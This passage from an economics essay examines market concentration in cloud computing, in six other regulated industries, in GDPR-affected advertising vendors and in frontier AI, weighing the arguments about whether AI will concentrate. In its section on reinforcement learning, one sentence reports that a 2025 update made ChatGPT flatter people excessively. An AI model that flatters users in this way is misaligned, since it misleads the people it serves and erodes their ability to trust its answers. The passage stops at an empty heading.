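- **Software licensing.** Many companies depend on Windows Server and Microsoft's database software. Microsoft changed its licences in 2019 so that customers could no longer use many of their newly bought licences on the servers of AWS, Google or Alibaba without paying extra. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* describes the British regulator's finding that Microsoft's terms make its software more expensive to run on rival clouds.

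Microsoft's licensing probably helped it catch up with Amazon, so a barrier that harms customers may also have reduced Amazon's dominance. Concentration has not obviously raised prices. AWS has cut its prices more than 100 times since 2006. But it made $39.8 billion of operating profit on $107.6 billion of sales in 2024, a margin of 37%, which suggests that customers have received only part of the cost savings.

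### The few early legal decisions

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision developed a video recorder that stored each customer's recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television networks and film studios sued Cablevision for copyright infringement. In August 2008 a federal appeals court ruled for Cablevision, holding that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, and that playing a customer's own copy back to them was not a public performance. Any company that stored files for customers could have faced similar lawsuits, so the ruling made such businesses less risky.

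In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment* (2011), the economist Josh Lerner compared venture capital investment in American cloud companies with investment in Europe, where the ruling did not apply. He estimated that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment in American firms over two and a half years.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, paid for the study. Its members included Google and Microsoft, according to IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011), and both stood to gain from weaker copyright liability. Comparing two regions is a sensible method. Few people expected the ruling, so investors are unlikely to have acted on it early. But the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the ruling, and any difference in how the financial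 crisis hit American and European investors would distort the estimate. Even Techdirt, which welcomed the result in *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations* (2011), questioned how much of the increase the ruling had caused.

Even if Lerner is right, the ruling did little to shape the market for cloud infrastructure. The $1.3 billion, spread over two and a half years, would not have paid for a worldwide network of data centres, and start-ups often rented their servers from Amazon. The ruling may have brought in many new software companies while adding customers for the leading provider. Cheap rented servers had a similar effect, because they let thousands of software firms start without buying machines. The market for online software has far more sellers than the market for the servers it runs on.

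Security certification favoured established providers more directly. In 2011 the US government created FedRAMP, a programme that sets common security requirements for the cloud services that federal agencies buy. Providers told Congress's auditor that certification cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. AWS could easily afford that, but a small software company might not be able to. A software company can also rely on its cloud provider's certification for part of its own, which gives it a reason to choose a certified provider.

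Government contracts favoured the same companies. In 2013 Amazon won a contract worth about $600 million to build a cloud for the CIA, despite a protest from IBM, and the deal reassured other cautious buyers. In 2019 the Defense Department awarded a contract worth up to $10 billion to Microsoft alone. It cancelled that contract in 2021 after Amazon sued, then split a replacement contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

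These decisions probably strengthened the leaders, but they came too late to create them. AWS led the market before FedRAMP or the CIA contract existed. Britain's market also became highly concentrated, even though neither FedRAMP nor the Cablevision ruling applied there.

### Britain's investigation and voluntary commitments

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded on July 31, 2025, after a 21-month investigation, that competition in cloud services was not working well (*Summary of final decision*, 2025). British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* attributes the lack of choice to egress fees, poor interoperability and Microsoft's licences, and does not list committed-spend discounts among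 the causes.

A low switching rate alone does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers stay too. It also leaves out new spending, where firms compete hardest. With the market growing nearly 30% a year, more than a fifth of each year's spending is new, and a rival can win some of it without persuading anyone to leave. Microsoft and Google grew while few customers switched, much as new domain name registrars first won new names rather than existing ones. But much of the new spending comes from existing customers, who have reasons to stay with their current provider. Switching will matter more once growth slows.

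The CMA recommended an investigation into whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status", which would let it write specific rules for each company. Both companies rejected its findings. In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from them instead of opening the investigation. *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*, by the law firm Steptoe, connects this choice with the regulator's wider preference for negotiated outcomes and with the lack of a monopoly in cloud services. The CMA argued that this approach would be faster and noted that it could still open a formal investigation.

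The CMA checked progress on October 16, 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft had connected their data centres directly to those of rivals, starting with Google, and had dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider. They had also given customers and rivals a way to request better links between services, and offered AI tools to help customers move. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across several clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027, and Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that a full investigation is still possible.

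AWS welcomed the check and said it had continued to invest in tools that work across clouds. Microsoft was pleased that the CMA had not proposed special status for its cloud business, but disagreed with a separate proposal to give it that status in business software, including Windows, Office and databases. The proposal matters for cloud computing because the CMA wants to look early at how Microsoft licenses this software to rival cloud providers. The CMA's deadline for a final decision is February 13, 2027.

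### Europe's two laws

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives every cloud customer a right to switch providers. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within another 30 days. Until January 12, 2027, it can charge only what the move costs, and after that it cannot charge for switching.

The Data Act affected the market before it applied. Google, AWS and Microsoft began waiving egress fees for departing customers in early 2024, within a few months of the law's adoption. They did so worldwide, so Britain's voluntary commitments were probably only part of the reason.

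Hogg and Bulla, who work at a Washington think tank, call the end of these fees "benignly unproductive". Simple arithmetic supports their view for customers who leave completely. If moving 100 terabytes also requires two engineers for six months, at $200,000 a year each, their time costs $200,000, about 25 times the fee. The fee matters more to a customer who uses two providers at once, because moving that much data every month would cost more than $90,000 a year. The Data Act still lets providers charge such customers, but only at cost. Hogg and Bulla want lawmakers to target how large providers bundle their products instead of targeting the fees.

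The second law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Among other tests, a company normally needs 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU to qualify. Cloud services did not meet these tests, largely because they sell to organizations and their individual users are hard to count. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations that relied on broader criteria, such as lock-in and switching costs. On December 8, 2026, it designated AWS and Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers.

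The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives its reasons. AWS and Azure are the two largest providers in the EU and have led for nearly two decades, and their proprietary features make it difficult to switch. The Commission also thinks that large investments in AI services strengthen their position. (Both companies also hold stakes in leading AI developers.)

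They have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they do not. They will have to let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and cannot restrict customers from switching between software services on their clouds. According to a Commission official cited by Faisal, they also cannot use data from the services they host to compete with those services, or impose disproportionate penalties on customers who end a contract. Kirkwood points out that few of the DMA's other duties suit cloud computing. A third investigation, into whether the law fits the industry, is still open. Even the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and supported the designations, wants the Commission to adapt the duties.

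Amazon plans to appeal. Its lawyer Andrew DeVore argued that the decision could deter investment and raise costs for European organizations. Grajek and Röller's finding that access rules reduced telecoms investment lends his concern some support. But those rules forced companies to lease their networks to rivals, and the DMA requires much less of cloud providers. Microsoft objected that the Commission had ignored Google Cloud's growth. This objection has some merit because Google's world share has roughly tripled in a decade, and it can now recruit AWS and Azure customers under rules that do not bind it. But Google is still much smaller in Europe, and the DMA's criteria concern a lasting position, not recent growth.

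In *Clouded Judgment* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics makes the strongest legal argument against the decision, which is that the Commission confuses size with gatekeeping. An app developer must go through Apple to reach iPhone owners, but a travel website can reach the same customers from any cloud, and those customers don't know or care which one it uses. The Commission's best answer is that a business cannot easily leave a cloud once it has built its systems there. That is a reason to regulate switching, but it may not make AWS a gateway in the sense the law requires.

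### What has changed so far

| Barrier | What has changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for leaving | The large providers waive them, and the EU bans them from January 2027 | Little |
| Fees for using two providers | EU law limits them to cost | Ordinary fees in most other countries |
| Links between data centres | AWS and Microsoft have connected to rivals, starting with Google | Links to many smaller providers |
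| Logins and permissions | Customers can request better links | Each provider still has its own system |
| Proprietary services | AI tools can help with rewriting software | Customers still have to rebuild and test |
| Committed spending | EU customers can leave on two months' notice | The discounts, and possible charges for ending a contract early |
| Microsoft's licences | The CMA may act after February 2027 | The extra cost on rival clouds |
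| Capital and range of services | Nothing | Both, and the leaders keep spending more |

The remedies have mostly removed the barriers that cost the providers least to give up. It is too early to measure whether customers have responded. The CMA's October check covered what the companies had done but gave no new switching rate to compare with the 1% in its 2025 findings. *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November the CMA was asking developers how easily they could move, with responses due on December 3. The gatekeeper duties do not bind until June 2027.

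Even good data on market shares will be hard to interpret, because the AI boom is changing what customers buy as the rules take effect. The best test would compare how customers switch providers in the EU and in the United States, which has no equivalent of the Data Act. But the providers waived their exit fees everywhere in 2024, and if they keep extending European changes to the rest of the world, the comparison will show little difference even if the rules work.

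## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Cloud computing became concentrated with hardly any early rules, so a few large firms can come to dominate an industry without much early regulation. The other six industries did have early rules, and it is harder to tell how much those rules affected market structure.

| Industry | Early rule | How it acted | Market before and after | Best comparison | Reversal and result |
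|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telephones | State entry bans; 1921 merger law | Kept out second companies and let rivals merge | Bell had 50% of telephones in 1908 and 83% in 1939 | Local service, long distance and equipment, which had different rules | Break-up after 63 years; AT&T's long-distance share fell from 90% to about half in a decade |
| Television and mobile phones | 1952 channel plan; two mobile licences per area in the 1980s | Capped the number of sellers | TV went from four networks to three; mobile began with two per city | The same markets after the FCC or new technology made more room | TV: a fourth network after 34 years. Mobile: about 12 years, then five or more networks, now three |
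| Internet access | Telephone companies had to sell lines to any provider | Gave entrants access | Almost 6,000 providers by 1998 | Dial-up and cable, which had no such duty | The FCC ended the duty for DSL in 2005, 25 years after its 1980 rules; most homes had two suppliers |
| Domain names | 1993 contract with one company | Gave one firm the whole market | One seller until 1999 | Registrars and the .com registry | Registrars: after 6 years, and the first firm's share fell to 26% by 2003. Registry: never |
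| Biotech medicines | 1962 trial requirement; 1980 patent ruling | Raised the cost of selling; gave inventors an asset to license | Few research firms in the mid-1970s and 403 by 1988, but few sellers per disease | The US, Japan, Switzerland and Britain | None, but a 1983 law cut costs for rare diseases, and some start-ups became sellers |
| Modified seeds | Plant patents from 1985; approval of each trait from 1986 | Let owners exclude rivals; added a fixed cost | Soybean seed HHI rose from 900 to 2,300 in under 20 years | Developing traits and selling seed | Partial: lighter rules for gene-edited crops after about 30 years; small developers entered but sell little |
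| Cloud computing | Almost none | – | One main seller in 2006; three with 63% of the world market in 2026 | China, where other firms lead | Nothing to reverse; the first switching rules came after 19 years |

### Caps and compliance costs

Caps on the number of sellers had the strongest effect. Each area of the United States still had two mobile phone networks in 1991, even though the number of subscribers had grown more than seventyfold since 1984. Stewart (2010) notes in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* that the FCC decides which firms can enter the wireless market when it allocates spectrum.

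But a cap on the number of firms matters only if the market would otherwise support more of them. The United States no longer limits each city to two mobile networks and now has three national ones, so the cap's long-run effect may have been one fewer network per city.

How long a cap lasts seems to depend on whether it has an end date. Bell's patents expired on schedule, and the government opened domain name registration in 1998, as the original contract was running out. The television channel plan and the state bans on rival telephone companies had no end date and lasted for decades.

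Compliance costs matter most in small markets, which have few firms to lose. Under the formula N = √(S/F), a given compliance cost cuts the number of firms by the same proportion in a market of any size. If the sunk cost rises from 100 to 400, a market of 40,000 goes from twenty firms to ten, which customers may hardly notice. But a market of 400 goes from two firms to one, and a market of 300 goes from one firm to none. This matches the record in seeds, where farmers can buy engineered corn from several companies but hardly any engineered vegetables.

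Some small markets are exceptions because the cost of approval can shrink with the market if regulators allow it. Genzyme could sell a drug for a very rare disease because its main trial needed only twelve patients, and the virus-resistant papaya needed few foreign approvals. Large markets can also lose companies, as when the number developing pesticides fell from 33 to 19 while testing grew to almost half of research spending.

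Stewart adds that firms almost never bear a compliance burden equally, and that uncertainty about how long approval will take increases the burden. That uncertainty is probably worst for a small firm with one product, which has no other sales to fund it while it waits.

### Access rules and standards

Access rules brought in many new firms, but only in the part of the industry they covered. Hundreds of registrars sell .com names, but one company runs the registry. Thousands of internet providers competed using telephone lines that, in most places, belonged to one local company.

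Two access rules had much less effect. Hardly any independent telephone companies accepted the terms AT&T offered after 1913 for use of its long-distance lines, and several companies that entered under the 1996 leasing rules soon went bankrupt. The terms probably explain the difference. Internet providers bought ordinary business lines at a flat price, and registrars all paid the same wholesale price for the same service. The companies that entered under the 1996 rules needed equipment space and wires that telephone companies had never sold separately, and courts were still reviewing the rules.

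Access to one input does little to help a company if a rival controls another. The 1956 decree gave telephone equipment makers access to Bell's patents but did not open Bell's purchasing to them, so the patents helped them little.

Access does not always need a rule. Amazon rents cloud servers to almost anyone because it is profitable, and thousands of software firms started on them. The early Bell companies had more to gain from refusing to connect rivals, since a connected rival could take their telephone customers.

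Official standards had the most force when a government could keep other products off the market. European governments could do this for GSM through mobile licences, but the US government could not do it for the OSI network protocols. In 1962 Congress did it without licences, by banning the sale of new television sets that could not receive UHF channels.

The kind of standard matters as well. Stewart distinguishes specification standards, which dictate a design, from performance standards, which set a result and let firms choose how to achieve it. Requiring AMPS or GSM was closer to a specification standard, while the FCC's later telephone rules were closer to a performance standard because they let any device that did not harm the network connect, so customers could buy from any maker. Performance standards should leave more room for newcomers with a different design, but two examples are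 weak evidence for a general rule.

### Concentration without rules

Strong economies of scale can concentrate an industry on their own, as they did in cloud computing and in Klepper's account of the car industry. China's cloud rules changed which firms lead the market but hardly changed how concentrated it is.

Long-distance telephone service is the best counterexample, because AT&T lost much of its share there once rivals had a guaranteed connection, despite clear economies of scale. One likely reason is that a long-distance network has a fairly fixed cost, so a large market has room for several networks. In cloud computing, the leaders spend more as the market grows, which leaves little extra room for other firms. An access rule can therefore do more for competition in an industry with fairly fixed costs than in one where the leaders' spending grows with the market.

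This also means that rules and costs can both help explain the outcome in most of these cases. Telephone customers wanted one network, but that did not require one company to make all the telephones. Similarly, a domain ending needs one registry, but the registry's contract did not have to renew by default.

### Measuring the effect in privacy law

None of the seven industries isolates the effect of compliance costs, because approval rules came along with patents, mergers and research races. Privacy law comes closer because it imposed new duties on many firms on the same date.

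*Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) uses a model to explain why such duties might favour large firms. In the model, a general website covers all of a reader's interests fairly well, and a specialist site covers a few of them better. Both earn more from advertising if they can use the reader's data. The law then makes each site ask for consent, which takes the reader the same time and causes the same annoyance at either site.

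Suppose the general site has a quality of 6 and the specialist, which covers a fifth of the reader's interests, has a quality of 10. Adding the specialist gives the reader 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 in extra value. If the burden of giving consent is 1, the specialist loses the reader by asking for it. The general site can ask and keep the reader, because it adds 4.8 even for someone who already reads the specialist.

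Suppose a site with all of the reader's attention would earn 100 from targeted advertising and 50 from untargeted advertising. The specialist earns 20 if it can use data and 10 if it cannot. If it costs 15 to enter, the specialist enters only without the law. The law therefore raises the general site's revenue from 80 to 100, even though that site must also ask for consent.

The effect is weaker where customers pay for the product, because a specialist can cut its price to make up for the trouble of consenting, which a free website cannot do. Campbell and colleagues suggest that simpler, standard consent forms, or letting people consent once for all firms, would reduce the problem. They assume that readers don't mind how firms use their data, apart from the trouble of giving consent, so their model can't be used to judge how much privacy is worth.

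The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provided a test when its rules on personal data became enforceable on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and similar services. Their software opened the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made it look like a visitor from France, and recorded which vendors each page contacted.

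| | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| HHI, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

The HHI values are low because they are based on links to websites, not revenue, and most sites use many vendors. In the first case, they also combine many kinds of service, and the HHI was much higher in narrower categories. For visitor statistics, where Google Analytics leads, it rose from 4,116 to 4,355 in a week. US authorities look closely at mergers that raise the HHI by 100 points in a market that concentrated.

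Websites mostly kept the largest vendors. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook also lost websites, but proportionally fewer than their rivals, so their shares rose. Among the other vendors, the HHI fell slightly.

The GDPR probably caused the first week's change. Three quarters of the fall in vendor numbers happened within days of the deadline, and few other events could have caused that. But Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, because the law also covered foreign sites that served Europeans and some firms changed their practices everywhere.

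The reason the effect faded is harder to explain. By the end of the year, the overall HHI was back where it started. Of the four largest kinds of vendor, only advertising was still more concentrated than before, by about 6%. Weak enforcement is one possible reason, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020. Ordinary growth is another. Websites had been adding vendors at about 6% a year before the law, which would account for about a fifth of the recovery. Johnson and colleagues found that vendor numbers fell and concentration rose at two later moments of pressure, a stricter industry consent system in 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in 2021, which supports the enforcement explanation.

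The results do not confirm the consent model. Concentration rose by 25 points whether or not sites used a standard consent tool. That may be because sites rarely showed visitors a list of their vendors, so visitors seldom had a chance to reject unfamiliar ones. The websites themselves chose the large vendors, perhaps because they expected large vendors to comply better or because those vendors had better products. The rise in concentration would be less worrying if the reason was better products.

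Data on entry suggest a larger effect. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews this literature. In one of the studies it covers, Koutroumpis and colleagues compared British industries by how much attention they got from the privacy regulator, and found 12% less entry and 13% more exit in the industries that got more. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the number of venture capital deals for European technology firms fell by 26% relative to the United States. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, that comparison counts the move twice, so the true fall may be smaller.

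Surveys suggest that fixed costs are one cause. In one survey, 74% of small and mid-sized organizations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance. Spending $100,000 takes 10% of a year's revenue for a firm with sales of $1 million and 0.1% for a firm with sales of $100 million. However, Johnson also cites a German survey in which larger firms seemed more likely than small ones to say that data protection rules affected their innovation, for better or worse.

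Google and Facebook already led their markets when the GDPR took effect in 2018, so it was not an early rule in the sense used for the seven industries. It gives a reasonable idea of how a general compliance duty affects an industry with established leaders, but it cannot show what the same duty would have done in 2000, when there were fewer such firms to turn to.

### How much seven cases can prove

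There are only seven cases, and several of them are connected. The FCC made the main rules for telephones, spectrum and internet access, and the Bell companies were central to all three. The National Science Foundation set the early terms for both the internet backbone and domain names. One Supreme Court decision in 1980 underlies the patents on both biotech medicines and modified seeds. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States, so a feature of American law or politics could be mistaken for a general pattern.

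These industries are also famous, which usually means something dramatic happened in them. Suppose a hundred new industries had early rules, which had a lasting effect in ten. If historians wrote mainly about those ten, a reader would conclude that early rules nearly always matter. The missing cases are industries whose early rules made no difference, and nobody has a list of them. Cloud computing is the only one of the seven with almost no early rules, so there is even less evidence on what happens without them.

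Rules also respond to market structure. The European Union has put special duties on AWS and Azure because they are large, so a researcher who compared markets with and without such duties would find the regulated ones more concentrated, even if the duties had not caused the concentration. This bias can hide a real effect. Grajek and Röller did not find that access rules reduced telecoms investment until they corrected for it.

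Firms that are already ahead also help to write the rules. The 1956 decree largely followed terms that AT&T had proposed, and Verisign negotiated its contract. In such cases the rule may reflect an existing lead instead of creating one. But leading firms do not always get the rules they want. AT&T wanted a single cellular network in each area, but the FCC licensed two. Most of the Bell companies wanted internet providers to pay access charges, and the FCC refused.

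Comparisons within one industry are the least exposed to these problems. In the .net tender, for example, neither lobbying history nor the choice of famous cases can explain why Verisign's price fell for .net in 2005 but not for .com. These comparisons are much better evidence about prices and entry in one part of an industry than about whether the whole industry would have looked different under other rules.

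## The market for frontier AI: is it concentrating on its own?

Frontier AI developers are in the middle of a chain of markets. A company that sells an AI product usually pays a developer to use its model. The developer owns or rents data centres to train and run that model, and the data centres use specialized chips. The markets for products, models, data centres and chips have different structures, and a firm that is strong in one can use that position to compete in the next.

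### The four layers

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) still describes Nvidia's position as a quasi-monopoly. The 98% figure excludes the AI chips Google designs for itself. AMD and Intel are also trying to win customers from Nvidia.

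The companies that lead cloud computing are also the main owners of AI data centres. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the FCC, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of the computing power for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). The market for AI computing power still has newcomers. American Affairs counts Oracle as a recent addition to the largest firms and lists smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius.

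OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the most capable models, and xAI is close behind. Several other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, puts these models about six months behind the leaders.

The model layer was more concentrated at the end of 2023, when OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, took 30%. Google DeepMind had 7%. Counting OpenAI and Microsoft as one supplier gives an HHI of at least 4,800. By November 2024, 16 developers had a model that outperformed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $25 billion in March 2026, but Anthropic was narrowing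 the gap, according to a press report that Goldstein and Salib cite.

Newcomers have sometimes overtaken much richer firms. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic got ahead of Google. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter.

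Some smaller firms have stopped competing at the frontier. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. *The Great AI Reset*, an opinion piece in Finance Magnates, cites a count by the research group SOMO that 15 of the 25 acquisitions large technology companies announced in one year involved AI firms.

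Prices have fallen quickly. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model. That August, it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, o3's more capable successor.

Applications are the least settled layer. Model developers sell their own applications, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and compete with independent firms that pay to use the same models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whether large firms or entrepreneurs build the important applications will depend on who controls the underlying infrastructure.

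### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra start from the cost structure. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller one to adapt it to each kind of use, and comparatively little each time somebody uses it, so its cost per customer falls as it gains customers. Spending on computing power for the largest models has roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. Google's Gemini Ultra needed about $130 million of computing power in 2023, and at that rate of growth an equivalent model in 2026 would need almost $4 billion.

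Economies of scope, the savings from serving many markets with one product, also push the market toward concentration. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice. Laser makers could not spread their research costs across uses this way, which is probably why they avoided a shakeout.

Rising costs do not reduce the number of firms if the market grows just as fast. In the formula N = √(S/F), the number of firms the market has room for (N) depends on the ratio of market size (S) to sunk cost (F). If training costs triple in a year while sales only double, N falls by about 18%, and three such years would cut it nearly in half. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or sales will grow faster.

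They also describe a feedback loop that earlier industries did not have. Developers use their own models to build the next ones, so the firm with the best model may improve fastest and widen its lead. Google reported in late 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. But several developers have held the lead in the past three years, so the loop has not yet been strong enough to give any of them a lasting lead.

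Early entrants have other advantages. Skilled engineers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips, so a new firm has to pay more to attract them. A study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler, the program that collects text for training. Later entrants may therefore have to pay for material that the first developers gathered for free. Google and Meta also have their own data from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

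In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect concentration for a different reason. They draw on the economist David Teece's 1986 distinction between control over an invention and control over its complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from it. Brands and distribution, for example, have kept Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk dominant in insulin more than twenty years after key patents expired. They think AI developers cannot keep their methods secret for long, but a rival also needs computing power, the systems to serve millions of users, legally usable data, safety expertise and ongoing user feedback. A few large companies hold most of these.

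A leak in 2023 tested the first half of this argument. Meta had offered its Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online about a week after Meta began taking requests. Universities and start-ups released improved versions within a month. By the end of the year, nearly 30% of new language models from such groups were based on Llama or its descendants. Secrecy had failed, as Azoulay and colleagues expected, but these groups still lacked the computing power and customers of the largest firms. Azoulay and colleagues also predict that newcomers will end up mainly in applications, as they did on smartphones.

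Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for competition was one large "rogue" company that gave its models away, and they doubted that Meta would do so indefinitely. They were right about Meta, which launched a new model, Muse Spark, in 2026 without releasing its weights (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). But open models no longer depend on Meta. Developers have published more than 150,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, and OpenAI has released open-weight models alongside its closed ones.

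### The case against

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI looks like a natural monopoly, and that governments should act before one firm is strong enough to resist. Goldstein and Salib reply that three features of the industry make a monopoly unlikely.

Training the best AI model in the world is very expensive, but competitors can imitate it quickly because a slightly worse or slightly later model costs much less to train. By one estimate, better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, and doubling performance can take hundreds or thousands of times as much computing power. If doubling takes a thousand times as much, a model 10% worse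 than the best needs only about a third of the computing power, and one 20% worse needs about a tenth.

The claim that followers can cheaply match the leaders after six months depends on both effects. Better methods alone would cut a follower's costs by only about 40% in that time. The rest of the saving comes from accepting a slightly weaker model, which is fine for summarizing emails but may not be for a long programming task in which small errors add up. The imitation argument is therefore strongest for everyday uses.

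DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example of a developer catching up at a much lower cost. It cost just over $5 million to train in late 2024 and far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. The $5 million leaves out earlier research and experiments. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves them out too, and that anyone can now repeat the result at a similar price. But Korinek and Vipra point out that the leading developers have published much less of their research since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which makes them harder to imitate.

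Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they give a model hard problems with answers that a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its parameters to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. The scarce input is a good supply of problems and simulated environments, which engineers build, rather than data from users. This would weaken the network effect that Narechania and Sitaraman expect, in which a popular model collects more data from its users, improves and becomes more popular. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter people excessively.

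This is a good answer to the data argument, which Korinek and Vipra already considered weaker for AI than for social media. It does not address the argument about costs, because reinforcement learning also takes computing power and expensive engineers. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if models have to learn jobs such as an electrician's in the real world.

Firms invest in research because they expect to earn more than their costs for a while, and patents exist to protect those temporary profits. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on growth driven by this kind of investment. Goldstein and Salib infer that innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to push them but can still profit from success. They think AI may be near that point, since the leaders earn a premium until imitators catch up. They therefore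 advise governments to do nothing about market power for now. They particularly oppose utility-style regulation of prices and quality, because nobody can predict which research will work.

This last feature is a reason to tolerate a few large firms, but it doesn't suggest that many firms will compete. It also depends on the first feature, fast imitation, because the leaders' profits would last without it.

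Fixed costs are the other main point of dispute. Goldstein and Salib compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, and conclude that the cost is too small to keep rivals out. With an S of 13 and an F of 1, the formula gives three or four firms, or five if the whole market was twice OpenAI's revenue. These numbers are rough, and including the cost of failed experiments and staff would lower the count. They support the claim that AI is not a natural monopoly, but they also suggest that the market has room for only a handful of frontier developers. In the essay's sketch of 2045, four companies lead, each with $10 trillion in yearly revenue and a 1% profit margin, so the market would be highly concentrated but customers would still get low prices.

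Low prices today do not show that the market will stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that developers were charging barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. Many online platforms also lost money for years before a shakeout left one or two of them with large profits. Fierce price competition can also reduce the number of firms a market can support, as in Polo's models.

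Switching costs may also be higher than they seem. An application can switch models with a small change to its code, and the coding tool Cursor combines models from several developers. But Xu and colleagues point out that a company learns over time how a particular model behaves, where it fails and how to adapt it, and may lose some of that knowledge if it switches. In their mathematical model, a developer sets its price before a rival arrives. If customers learn little from using its model, the developer charges a high price and lets them leave later, but if they learn a lot, it charges a low price to build up their experience and lock them in. This result is theoretical, and the effect weakens if customers can apply what they have learned to another model.

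### Two facts that decide the outcome

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) reduces much of this dispute to two questions: how much money it takes to build a competitive model, and how interchangeable the models become. Combining the answers gives four possible markets.

| | Cheap to build | Expensive to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: many suppliers, as with drugs after their patents expire. Profits move to applications. | Brent Crude AI: similar products from a few very large producers, as with oil. Profits move to infrastructure. |
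| **Models differ** | Specialized Frontiers: separate leaders in separate fields, with their own data. | Big AI: each generation needs more computing power, data and money, and a few firms earn large profits. |

According to Gahntz, only one of his four scenarios, Big AI, would justify the current valuations of the leading developers, while suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four. He writes for European policymakers and works with groups that favour a less concentrated technology industry, but the scenarios do not depend on his politics.

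Two arguments against concentration are in tension. Goldstein and Salib argue that models are easy to copy, but also that customers care about differences between them, such as Claude's personality or its skill at writing code. These differences protect small firms only if models are cheap to build. If models are expensive to build, the differences reduce the pressure on prices and lead to Big AI.

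The market currently fits more than one category. Models that are a few months old are close to Generic AI, since people can download good ones for free. The newest models are expensive to build, and they are either Brent Crude AI or Big AI, depending on how many customers would accept a rival's model instead. The best evidence would be how customers respond when one developer raises its price, or when a cheaper model comes within a few months of the best.

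### What a bust would do

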